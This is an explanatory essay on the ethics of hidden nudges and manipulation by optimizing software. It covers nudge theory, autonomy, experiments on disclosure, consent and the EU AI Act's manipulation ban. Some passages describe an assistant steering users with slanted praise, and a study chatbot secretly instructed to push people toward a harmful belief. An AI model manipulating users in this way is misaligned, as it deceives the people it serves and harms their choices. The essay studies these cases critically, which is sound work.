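| (d) Assistant's wording | Yes, if she thinks the advice is impartial | No: it works through her reasoning | Yes, if the salad seems worse than it is | Probably | Yes |

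No version has the same clear answer under every account. The flashed image comes closest, although it is the version least likely to work on a phone. The assistant's wording comes next, and only the strict form of the bypassing-reason account rules it out as manipulation. Klenk's column has the same answer in every row because it depends on how the company picks its methods, and the company picks all four in the same way. Those answers could change to "no" if the company kept only variants that helped users see what they had reason to order.

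For the menu and the assistant, several answers depend on what the user believes about the company's aim. If she knew that the soup was at the top because it earned the company the most, she would have no false belief about its popularity, and the menu would no longer be hidden influence in the special sense, though it would still be careless.

These differences affect what a company would have to do to stop manipulating people. In the book experiment, more than half of readers chose a sponsored title despite a warning and labels. If manipulation has to be hidden, the chatbot was hardly manipulating readers who understood the labels, and the company still has to make labels that more people understand. If manipulation is trickery, a label doesn't help when the chatbot's caveats make rival books seem worse than they are, so someone has to check whether its descriptions are fair. If manipulation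 is carelessness, even fair descriptions may not be enough, and an inspector would want to see what the company rewards its chatbot for and how it chooses between versions.

Calling influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Most philosophers think that manipulation can be justified, for example to make a captured terrorist reveal where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, denies that it is even typically bad, since people constantly use small manipulations to put one another at ease. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. Barnhill suggests that in practice, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature that made people complain and asking whether that feature is a problem. Without using the word "manipulation", the app's user could complain that the company kept its aim from her,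 that it made the salad sound dull, or that it never checked what its software was doing to her.

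## Can hidden nudges be justified?

A food-ordering app has to list its dishes in some order, and the order will affect what people eat. If the company can't avoid influencing its users, perhaps it may as well influence them for the better. The best-known defence of nudging starts from this thought. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food as she thinks best for them, arrange it at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or try to give them what they would have chosen anyway. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend the second or third policy. The fourth sounds respectful, but if people's choices depend on the order, there may be nothing they would have chosen "anyway", which leaves the first policy.

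Their argument has four steps:

1. Somebody has to arrange the options, and any arrangement affects what some people choose.
2. It is therefore better to pick an arrangement that makes people better off.
3. A nudge leaves every option open, and people can refuse it at little cost.
4. So nudges that help people are permissible.

Sunstein and Thaler call this position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because the planner steers people towards their own good, and libertarian because anyone can opt out. Their main example is pensions. At one American company, 49% of new staff joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86% did when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. An employer needs some rule for people who never return the form. It could make everybody choose, but Sunstein and Thaler consider that paternalistic too, because some people would rather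 not choose.

None of the four steps mentions whether people notice the nudge. If the argument works, it justifies hidden nudges as well as open ones.

The first step establishes less than Sunstein and Thaler suggest. They define paternalism as trying to influence people's choices for their own good, but they show only that arrangements inevitably affect choices. A cafeteria director who orders the food at random affects what people eat without trying to steer them. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, calling paternalism inevitable is itself a framing trick, because people tend to accept whatever description of a situation they are given. That criticism seems fair, but it does little to weaken the argument about the cafeteria, where a random order has few advantages.

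### Better off by whose standard?

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", because a planner who used her own standard could justify almost anything. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) divides the cases into three kinds.

Some nudges steer people toward a result they already want. For example, a patient with heart disease means to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Sunstein compares nudges like this to a satnav, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination.

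Other people have a problem with self-control and know it. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on cigarette packets help him do it. The economist Robert Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, doubted that many people would admit to such a problem. Sunstein then asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue with self-control. (The question began by telling them that many people believe they do, which is something of a nudge.)

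The third kind is harder to judge because people approve of whatever they were nudged into. Mary prefers her default health insurance, a cheap plan with limited cover, but she would have preferred the expensive plan if that had been the default. Gretchen likes her high-calorie lunches, but after her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, she eats salad and likes that. A planner therefore can't use their approval to choose between nudges. Sunstein admits this, and suggests looking directly at people's welfare or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. He adds that the test still rules out some nudges, such as one that left Gretchen disliking the salad.

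Sugden thinks a person's approval afterwards isn't enough to justify a nudge. In a reply quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he considers Thomas, a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor steers him. If approval afterwards were the test, any nudge that changed Thomas's mind would make him better off by his own judgement. Sugden also rejects the idea that people have "latent" preferences underneath their mistakes, which a planner could find.

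Sugden seems right about cases like Mary's and Thomas's. People who keep the option a nudge steered them towards may be content with it, or may never have got round to changing it. When companies enrolled staff in pensions automatically, a majority kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, a rate that fewer than 1% of earlier employees had chosen. A goal someone states before the nudge is much better evidence of what she wants than her failure to complain afterwards.

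### Control over one's own thinking

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that nudges leave people's options open, but deny that this is enough to protect their autonomy. In a 2010 essay, which Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), they distinguish freedom, which is the range of alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, which is her control over her own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge that pushes people without persuading them can reduce their autonomy while barely affecting their freedom.

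Hausman and Welch ask readers to suppose that subliminal messages worked very well and that a government flashed "Brush your teeth!" during popular television programmes. Viewers could still refuse to brush, and those who obeyed would have healthier teeth. Hausman and Welch nevertheless think this might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because a driver who buckles up resentfully has at least made her own decision.

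The toothbrush message helps people and passes the third step of Thaler and Sunstein's argument. But it fails the first step, because a television programme can be shown without hidden messages, whereas a cafeteria has to put its food in some order. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. They also think it matters whether a nudge distorts people's thinking more than the arrangement it replaces. But they distinguish a deliberate influence from an accidental one of equal strength, because the deliberate one "imposes the will of one agent on another".

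Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that people keep their agency because they remain free to choose, and that they always exercise it within some choice architecture. This is a good answer to the claim that nudges abolish choice, but it doesn't address the complaint about someone else's will, which concerns who arranged the choices and why.

The philosopher Neil Levy takes a more radical view in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that well-designed nudges don't bypass reasoning at all, because they give people reasons. His hardest case is the order of names on a ballot paper. Candidates at the top get slightly more votes. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, an estimated 0.7% of votes come from people who simply number them from top to bottom. Levy suggests that voters who seem to be choosing thoughtlessly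 are treating the top place as an implicit recommendation. The recommendation is a poor one, since the order is set by a draw or the alphabet, but following recommendations is usually sensible. The effect is also strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, who have the most reason to rely on advice.

Levy treats defaults in the same way. In one experiment, 54% of lung specialists ordered a scan for a patient described to them. When others were told that a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The experimenters called this a bias. Levy replies that another doctor's judgement is evidence, and that the specialists were right to give it some weight.

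Levy's argument is persuasive about the doctors, and it explains why a default can influence careful people. It fits the toothbrush message less well, since a viewer can't treat a message as advice if she never sees it, and Levy leaves open whether some nudges work without giving people reasons. His defence also depends on the advice being sound. A bad default gives people a bad reason, and he thinks it can undermine their autonomy much as a lie can. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer also accepts that people can reason well while being nudged, but warns that designers can exploit people's self-guidance for the designers' own ends, including private profit.

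### Dignity

Jeremy Waldron's objection applies even if the nudge does a person good. Reviewing Sunstein's work in The New York Review of Books in 2014, Waldron complains that nudges exploit people's bad habits without correcting them. If he tends to order the first thing on a menu, a nudger puts the best dish first instead of teaching him to read further. He gets a better dinner but remains just as bad at choosing. Waldron sees some resemblance between the nudger and a colonial governor who gives the natives simple rules and keeps the real reasons to himself.

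He admits that the complaint can sound hysterical when applied to a pension default. He worries more about "nudge-world", where officials arrange nearly every choice a person makes and marketers also nudge people for their own profit. He would prefer help in becoming a better chooser.

The philosopher Joseph Heath replies in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism* that this objection relies on an outdated picture of the individual who reasons well unaided. Heath has a point, because nobody has time to become an expert on pensions, insurance and salt, and people can leave such decisions to others without losing their self-respect. But they usually want to choose which decisions to hand over and to whom, and nudgers don't ask them. Waldron himself suggests that the affront might be smaller if people could always find out what the nudgers were doing.

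### Who controls the nudger?

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objects to the power to nudge, whether or not anyone misuses it. He draws on Philip Pettit's republican view of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives without being answerable to them. On this view, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind. Grüne-Yanoff argues that a mandate to nudge gives a government arbitrary power over its citizens, so they are less free as soon as it receives the mandate.

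Andreas Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, accepts this view of freedom and tries to show that nudging can be compatible with it. He borrows Pettit's example of a man who wants to eat less sugar and gives his partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on condition that he can have it back at a day's notice. His partner interferes with what he eats, but only on the man's terms, so the man remains free. Control also doesn't require constant supervision. A rider who lets the reins hang loose while the horse is going the right way is still in control if she would pull on them when it strayed.

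Schmidt argues that citizens can control public nudging through elections, courts, a free press and campaigning groups, provided that a watchful person could discover the nudges and the reasons for them. He points out that car safety rules and farm subsidies also shape what people can buy, in ways that are harder to follow than a change in a pension default. Local bodies such as schools and hospitals can also run nudges in view of the people affected.

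This shows that accountable nudging is possible, which is all Schmidt needs to answer someone who thinks it impossible. It doesn't show that governments achieve it. *Nudge and Democracy* (Farrell, 2011) summarises an article in which Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that nudging provides little feedback from the people nudged. Someone whom a default has placed in an unsuitable pension may not discover it for thirty years, whereas a citizen who gets a parking fine knows whom to complain to.

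Schmidt then applies the objection to private companies. Their nudges usually lack both public scrutiny and democratic control, so anyone who fears uncontrolled power should want governments to restrain these companies, for instance by regulating the order in which shops and cafeterias present food. Waldron had already noticed that gently nudging customers may require a firm rule for shopkeepers.

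### When software arranges the options

In Thaler and Sunstein's argument, the choice architect is a person who has to put the cafeteria food somewhere and cares about the people eating it. Both conditions change when the architect is an optimizing system.

Their first step still holds, but it covers much less of what the system does. An interface must have some order, but it doesn't have to be the one that changes behaviour most, and finding that one takes a deliberate search. The noodle company tried twenty menus on many thousands of people, when it could have listed the dishes alphabetically or by price, or let users sort them. The search is more like the toothbrush message than the cafeteria counter, because nobody had to do it.

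The company could answer that it can't forget that menu 14 sells more soup, so even keeping the alphabetical list is now a choice made with knowledge of its effects. That is true, and testing can also show which layout helps people find what they want, so searching for the most effective menu isn't wrong in itself. But the company has to justify the search by its purpose, because saying that it had to choose some menu is no longer enough.

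Most commercial systems do not fit the second step of the argument, that it is better to arrange options well, because an optimizing system judges the arrangement by its own score. In a later version of the cafeteria story, one of the director's choices is simply to maximize profits, and Thaler and Sunstein's case for helpful nudges does not support that choice. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018) describes software as nudging when it tries to induce "user engagement" without coercion, deception or much change to the payoffs. Such software uses the same techniques as the cafeteria director, but without the aim of improving the user's welfare.

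Competition might restrain a cafeteria director, since a cafeteria that serves horrible food loses its customers. Sunstein and Thaler rely on this to some extent, but they concede that a director has considerable freedom where customers have no settled preferences. A learning system will find its gains among these customers. It can't sell soup to people who hate it, but it can sell soup to people who would have been about as happy with curry. Schmidt cites the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who argue that markets systematically reward firms for tricking customers in such situations. Gyms, for example, profit from people who sign long contracts because they are sure that this time they will go three times a week.

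The third step is true of each screen, since a user can quite easily decline any particular dish, but it is more doubtful over a year. Leaving a pension plan usually ends the nudge. When a user scrolls past the soup, however, a system that keeps updating uses her refusal as data and may use a different nudge the next day, and she may have no way to opt out of being steered.

Schmidt's defence of public nudging is also hard to extend to personalised menus. A watchful customer can work out why a cafeteria puts the salad at the front, but an app's user sees only her own menu and would struggle to work out why it is arranged that way. So would newspapers and campaigners, unless the company opened its records. Even a government that nudged in this way would weaken the control that Schmidt wants citizens to have over it.

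Defenders of personalisation can fairly reply that a uniform nudge suits some people and not others. Suppose that of every 100 users, 30 want to eat less, 10 want to gain weight after an illness, and 60 have no particular aim. A menu that lists the light dishes first helps the 30, hinders the 10, and steers the 60 towards a goal they don't have. Software that follows each person's goal can help the 40 who have one and show everyone else a plain list. The old pension default was also too uniform, since 3% of pay can't have been the right rate for everyone who kept it. Schmidt sees a further advantage in customised nudges, which can give people "choices over choices" by letting them decide whether and how to be nudged.

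This is a better case for nudging than any the cafeteria director could make, because she has only one counter for everyone. But it depends on how the system learns people's goals. If it infers them from past orders, it learns what people do, and people with a self-control problem do things they would rather not. Ted's purchase history would have suggested that he wanted to smoke. An app that relied on a year of someone's midnight chip orders would infer that she wanted the chips. It could serve her goals far better by asking her what they are.

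### One menu, two objectives

Suppose the app's user has told it that she wants to cut down on salt. The system lists the less salty dishes first and is scored on how well her orders fit that aim. She may not notice the reordering on a given evening, but it is still easy to justify because she chose the goal, as a driver chooses a satnav's destination. Nobody has to guess at her latent preferences or rely on her being pleased afterwards. She can still order a saltier dish from further down the menu, and if she can change the setting whenever she likes, she is in the same position as the man with the sweet cupboard. Waldron could object that the help has not made her any better at choosing, but she did choose to have it.

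But she hasn't agreed to everything that might raise the score. A system that searches freely might find that she eats less salt when it describes the soup as disgusting or falsely marks it as sold out. She asked it to sort the dishes, and asking for help with a goal doesn't authorise every method of reaching it.

Suppose the system puts the soup first because the company earns most on it. Some dish had to come first, but that doesn't justify choosing the soup. The user may well enjoy it and, like Gretchen, approve of the outcome. But her approval does little to justify the ranking, since she might have approved of the curry too. Levy's account makes the ranking even harder to justify, because if she takes the top place as a recommendation, she is trusting advice that nobody gave for her benefit.

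The company hasn't necessarily done something terrible. Restaurants have always steered diners towards profitable dishes, most people expect it, and choosing a soup matters much less than choosing a pension. The company might have a separate defence based on a shop's right to arrange its own window. But that would defend the nudge as ordinary commerce, with whatever limits people place on it, and the company couldn't use the moral justification for nudges that exist to help the person nudged.

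If the noodle soup happens to be low in salt, both systems will put it at the top, and the user couldn't tell them apart by looking at the screen. If the kitchen then doubled the salt, the first system would move the soup down, while the second would leave it at the top for as long as the soup kept making money. When a horse is already going the way Schmidt's rider wants, she is in control only if it would respond to the reins. The same condition applies to a user whose dinner happens to fit their diet tonight.

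Many companies would probably want a mixture, where the system first selects dishes that fit the user's diet and then ranks them by profit. That would respect her stated goal and let the company choose only where she had expressed no preference. It comes much closer to a nudge that Thaler and Sunstein could defend. But she might still think the first dish was the best one for her diet, when it was only the most profitable of several that fit.

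## Do disclosure and consent make hidden influence legitimate?

One line above the menu could correct that user's mistake: "These dishes all suit your diet. We earn most on the ones at the top." The company might reply that it doesn't need to print the line because it would explain the ranking to anyone who asked.

Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, set a standard that this reply might meet. Under the publicity principle they take from the philosopher John Rawls, a government shouldn't adopt any policy that it couldn't or wouldn't publicly justify to its people. Their practical reason is that indefensible policies tend to come out and embarrass the government. Their more important reason is respect, because officials who couldn't defend a policy to the people it affects are using those people as tools.

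The principle requires officials to be able to defend a practice in public, but it doesn't require them to disclose it. A head teacher can put fruit at the front of the canteen without telling pupils, as long as she would be happy to explain it to their parents. The noodle company could probably defend putting profitable dishes first, but it would find it harder to defend a menu that works for reasons it never looked into. However, willingness to defend a practice doesn't make it acceptable, since a government convinced of its cause might willingly defend flashing "Brush your teeth!" at television viewers.

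### Announcing a method and showing each use of it

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, describes a government that tries to reduce obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters, too brief to see, into a programme popular with people who eat badly. Thaler and Sunstein object to this even if the government announces it beforehand, because nobody could monitor what the government was doing. Bovens asks why they don't also object to their own example of a cafeteria that places healthy food where people are more likely to choose it.

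His answer depends on two kinds of transparency. With type transparency, the government tells people that it uses a certain kind of influence, which it can do as easily for subliminal pictures as for cafeteria layouts. With token transparency, people can recognise each instance as it happens. A diner can see that the carrots come first today, but a viewer can't consciously see the subliminal pictures of people eating carrots. Voters who approved such pictures would be signing a "blank check", and could only hope that the government didn't slip in advertisements for itself before the next election.

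Full token transparency might require a sign beside the food explaining that the canteen put the healthy snacks first because people take more of what comes first. Bovens expects such a sign to weaken the nudge, because these techniques "work best in the dark". People often correct themselves once they understand what is happening. For example, someone buying a new car will readily add an expensive radio that she would never buy on its own the next day, but if a friend points this out, she usually tries to be more consistent.

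Bovens therefore settles for transparency in principle, which requires only that a watchful person could spot the nudge, work out its purpose and expose it. A 2011 House of Lords report preferred direct disclosure on ethical grounds but accepted a weaker standard much like Bovens's, partly because telling people about a nudge might make it less effective.

Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen also distinguish nudges that act on automatic behaviour from nudges that act on deliberate choice. They count a nudge as transparent if the people it affects can work out its aim and method from the nudge itself. The table gives an example of each combination.

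| | Acts on automatic behaviour | Acts on deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Calm music while passengers board a plane | "Look right" painted on the road at a crossing |
| Not transparent | Smaller plates in a canteen | Quoting only an operation's survival rate, so that patients agree to it |

Hansen and Jespersen regard the survival-rate case as manipulation of choice, and the assistant's slanted praise of the soup belongs beside it.

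Sunstein maintains that nudges are generally transparent. That is true of a reminder or a satnav, but a personalised menu shows people the order of the dishes without the reason for it. Viktor Ivanković and Bart Engelen want societies to cultivate watchfulness, a disposition that helps people notice nudges and get round them. Watchfulness is sensible in a cafeteria, but on the app, where each user sees only her own menu, a button that switched to an alphabetical list would help her more.

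### What happens when people are told

Researchers have tested Bovens's worry that nudges work best in the dark. For *Warning* (2015), George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues asked several hundred Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that tells doctors how to treat someone who is too ill to decide. It covered five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. On some forms the researchers had already ticked the answers that would prolong life, and on others the answers that would minimise suffering. People could change any of these answers.

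Among participants who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% did when prolonging life was the default, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among participants told beforehand that the researchers had assigned them one of two opposite defaults, the gap was about 10 points (50.7% against 41.2%). Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still had an effect after the warning. This is true on average, but among the individual treatments the remaining effect was statistically significant only for dialysis. The warning also seems to have removed about two-fifths of the effect, which partly supports Bovens.

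*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns, Elena Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, tested disclosure with real money. The researchers gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would give to a climate fund. Most students saw a button suggesting €8. Some of these also read that the preselected amount might influence them, some that it was meant to encourage higher donations, and some both. The button raised donations even when students knew its purpose, but the result was unclear for those who read only that it might influence them. None of the notices significantly changed donations or made students feel more pressured or angry. However, each group had only about 43 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in donations.

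Steffel, Williams and Pogacar ran seven experiments for *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), one of them at a hot chocolate stand on a university campus. Some customers saw a sign saying the drink came with whipped cream unless they asked otherwise, and others saw one saying it came without. For some customers in each group, a second sign explained what the default was meant to do. Without the second sign, 100% took cream when it was standard and 6% when they had to ask. With the second sign, the figures were 90% and 2%. In another experiment, online workers could do extra surveys for two cents each. They completed an average of 9.6 surveys when the extra ones were already ticked and 7.0 when they had to tick them, and disclosure made no reliable difference.

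*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 such comparisons from 23 publications, covering nearly 16,000 people. On average, disclosure made nudges slightly more effective at changing behaviour, by 0.12 standard deviations. But two corrections for missing studies brought this figure slightly below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The effect also disappeared in the studies that included a group with no nudge. Disclosure seems unlikely to cause a large loss of effectiveness, at least for defaults, which made up 88% of the comparisons. Only two comparisons came from field studies, both about food.

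Disclosing a nudge can make it less effective. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews one study in which the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they were told about the default. Most of the studies in the review found no such drop, but Michaelsen gives several reasons not to draw strong conclusions from those results.

Many participants didn't take in the notice. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In others, the supposedly hidden nudge was easy to notice. In one experiment, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. The researcher was also usually the one nudging, often towards unpaid extra work, and many participants came from online panels where researchers approve their pay. They may take a notice explaining what the researcher hopes they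 will do as an instruction, whereas customers have no such reason to comply when they learn what a company hopes to sell them.

### If disclosure changes nothing

If people behave the same way after being told about a nudge, the nudger had no need to hide it, but the disclosure may not have protected those people either.

Whether this matters depends on why people's behaviour stays the same. Someone may understand a pension default and be glad of it, in which case she doesn't need protection. Or she may not have read the notice, or may have read it and still been unable to resist the default's influence. Steffel and colleagues favour this last explanation. A default gives people a starting point, so they think first of reasons to keep it, and knowing this doesn't tell them how to stop.

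Loewenstein and colleagues have evidence that not everyone had simply decided that the default suited them. After the first form, they told the remaining participants about the defaults and gave them a blank one. The answers still differed by 11 percentage points according to which default each person had first received. The researchers had assigned the defaults at random, so considered preferences can't explain the gap. (People may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent, and none of them was actually choosing how to die.)

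Steffel and colleagues did find that defaults had less effect when people were asked to say why they would prefer one option or the other, which made them consider both. A food app could similarly ask a user what she feels like eating before showing her the menu. This would probably protect her better than a notice, though the company would have less reason to want it.

Companies have reasons to favor disclosure. In an article for The Conversation, Steffel and co-authors report that people considered a default fairer when they knew beforehand what it was intended to do, and were more willing to deal again with whoever had set it. Paunov et al. (2022) found that people went along with a default more often when the disclosure was voluntary than when it was compulsory. A company might therefore gain trust by disclosing its influence without losing sales. The book experiment gives reason for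 concern, since more than half of the readers who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a promoted title.

Disclosure is still useful, because a user who learns how the company ranks dishes can switch to another app or complain to a newspaper, even if she orders the soup that evening. But a company that cites its notice as proof that customers chose freely should have to show that they understood the notice and could act on it.

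### Agreeing in advance

Consent could justify influence that disclosure can't, because the person being influenced has asked for it. Bovens finds little objectionable in someone rearranging her own fridge so that she reaches for the carrots, or knowingly picking a partner who will do it for her. She thought about the influence when she arranged it, even if she later takes the carrots without thinking.

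Suppose three people ask for influence they won't notice. A language learner agrees to let an app flash foreign words too briefly for her to see. A patient terrified of spiders agrees to let a therapist show him pictures of them just as briefly. A woman who shops too much late at night asks an app to make spending less tempting through whatever changes to her screen turn out to work.

All three could give valid consent, but a tick beside "personalise my experience" wouldn't be enough. Four conditions seem reasonable:

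1. **It is specific.** The learner agrees to Spanish nouns, so the app may not add the name of a soft drink. The shopper should agree to a list of methods as well as an aim, or the app might save her money by frightening her about debt.
2. **It is informed.** Each of them should know how good the evidence is and who profits. The shopper would want to know if a bank that sells savings accounts had paid for the app.
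3. **They can withdraw it.** Withdrawal needn't take effect at once. The shopper may sensibly ask for a day's delay, since midnight is exactly when she will want to switch the app off.
4. **They review it.** The app should ask again after a few months and show what it has done. It should also record at the start what she hopes to achieve, because an influence that changes her wishes could produce its own renewal.

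The patient's case shows that specific consent doesn't require notice of every instance. If the therapist announced each picture, he might tense up and spoil the treatment. He can agree not to know when the pictures appear, just as someone in a drug trial agrees not to know which pill she is taking. (The EU's AI Act leaves some room for medical treatment to which patients have explicitly consented.)

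The most serious objection is that people can't monitor what they can't perceive. The learner could withdraw her consent if the app flashed advertisements, but she wouldn't know to do so because she would never see them. The people who tried self-help tapes in 1991 had also agreed to hidden messages, and they couldn't tell when a tape was mislabeled. People's own impressions are therefore poor evidence that they are getting what they agreed to.

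Measurement helps less than one might hope. Suppose the shopper's weekly spending typically varies by £60 around its average, and the app really saves her £30 a week. It runs for 13 weeks chosen at random and rests for another 13, so that she can compare them. The typical error in the difference between the two averages is

60 × √(1/13 + 1/13) ≈ £24

After six months, she still couldn't be confident that the app was doing anything. The company could find out much sooner by pooling data from thousands of users, but she would have to trust it to report the result honestly.

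Personal consent also can't cover influence that reaches everyone in a place. The people of Eindhoven can't each choose their own street lighting. They can elect a council to decide for them, but Bovens doubts that this is equivalent, because some residents will have voted against being nudged. He therefore wants every resident to be able to detect a nudge, even if the majority has approved it.

### Letting someone else watch

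An independent auditor could do some of the monitoring that people can't do for themselves. She could compare the words an app flashed with the list the learner approved, or set up test accounts to see how the noodle company's menu differs between users. With access to the company's records, she could also see which versions it tried and what score it used to choose between them.

Bovens doesn't think watchdogs with sophisticated equipment are enough, because he thinks people want to be able to unmask manipulation themselves. That wish is reasonable but may be unrealistic for personalised software. An independent auditor who publishes her findings, combined with a switch that turns the influence off, would give the learner more control than a theoretical ability to notice it. The auditor must be independent because one who relied on the company for future work would have a reason to be lenient.

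Software might also warn people while the influence is happening. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice, for example about managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, about half of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

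People without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with them. The group with warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. This is a far bigger effect than the labels had on book buyers, perhaps because the tool explained the chatbot's goal and pointed to the words it was using. The experiment tested all the features together, so it can't show which mattered.

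Awareness didn't always make people resist. People given the warnings carried on without pushback in about 40% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%, and much more often argued with the advice or asked for something more specific. The researchers worry that a tool like this could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a chatbot they would do better to leave.

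The experiment also did not include an honest chatbot. The figures would have been the same if the warnings had made people resist all advice equally, so it is unclear whether the tool helped people tell good advice from bad.

A bigger obstacle is that the tool displayed the chatbot's own plan rather than detecting tactics itself. The chatbot had to choose a tactic and a hidden aim before writing each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people labelling the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. This fits Shen and colleagues' earlier finding that manipulative-sounding language hardly predicts how much people's beliefs shift.

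The tool therefore works only if whoever runs the chatbot cooperates, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to. A regulator could demand access to an assistant's plans, but that wouldn't help with menu 14, which was chosen by counting sales and has no plan behind it. The company could truthfully tell a user only that this menu sold more soup than nineteen others, and that the company doesn't know why.

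## What does the EU AI Act ban?

A company that doesn't know why its menu works can still break the law with it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright. The list begins with harmful manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording. A practice is illegal if it meets four conditions:

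1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
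4. This causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the largest fine under the Act. But the rules for enforcing the ban applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the prohibited practices.

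The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change its ban on manipulation. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans take effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

The Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but they aren't binding. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

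### How the wording changed

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was simpler.

| | 2021 draft | The law now |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal only | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to behaviour | Deployed "in order to" distort it | Has the objective or the effect of distorting it |
| Effect on the decision | Not mentioned | Must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed one |
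| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any kind, including financial, if significant |

By June 2023, when the European Parliament voted on its amendments, the text covered manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and it applied to systems that had the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. The addition of "effect" matters most for learning systems, because under the 2021 draft a company that had only told its software to maximise sales could have argued that it never intended to distort anyone's behaviour.

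Other changes narrowed the ban. The harm now has to be significant, and the ban now also requires an impaired decision. The wording on how likely the harm must be also changed late, from "likely" in Algolia's *Article 5*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, to "reasonably likely" in the final law.

### Which systems and techniques count

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines roughly as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or content. The food-ordering app's learning system probably qualifies, since it infers from past sales which menu to show. A cafeteria manager who arranges the counter by hand is outside the Act, even if the arrangement is manipulative. If the noodle company bought its system from a software firm, the ban applies to both companies, each within its own responsibilities. The Act exempts research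 and testing before a product's launch, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the exemption wouldn't cover the company's experiments on its customers.

The Act doesn't define "subliminal techniques". In its guidelines, the European Commission describes them in words close to those of Bermúdez and colleagues, as influence that people don't notice, or whose workings or effects they don't notice. It lists familiar techniques such as images that flash by during a video, speech masked by other sounds, faint touches and pictures hidden inside other pictures. It also mentions brain-computer interfaces, and gives the example of a game that uses a headset to read players' brain activity and secretly trains them to reveal their bank details.

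Two items on the list stretch the meaning of "subliminal" considerably, because they can involve stimuli in full view. One is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. The assistant might be doing this when it praises the soup and adds that salad is "also available". The other is temporal manipulation, in which a system alters people's sense of time and makes them impatient or dependent.

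A stranger item is "subvisual and subaudible cueing", which the Commission describes as stimuli "entirely undetectable by the human senses under normal conditions". *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, also refers to stimuli beyond human perception. Yet the Commission requires a subliminal technique to be capable of influencing behaviour, and stimuli that the senses can't detect at all don't influence anyone.

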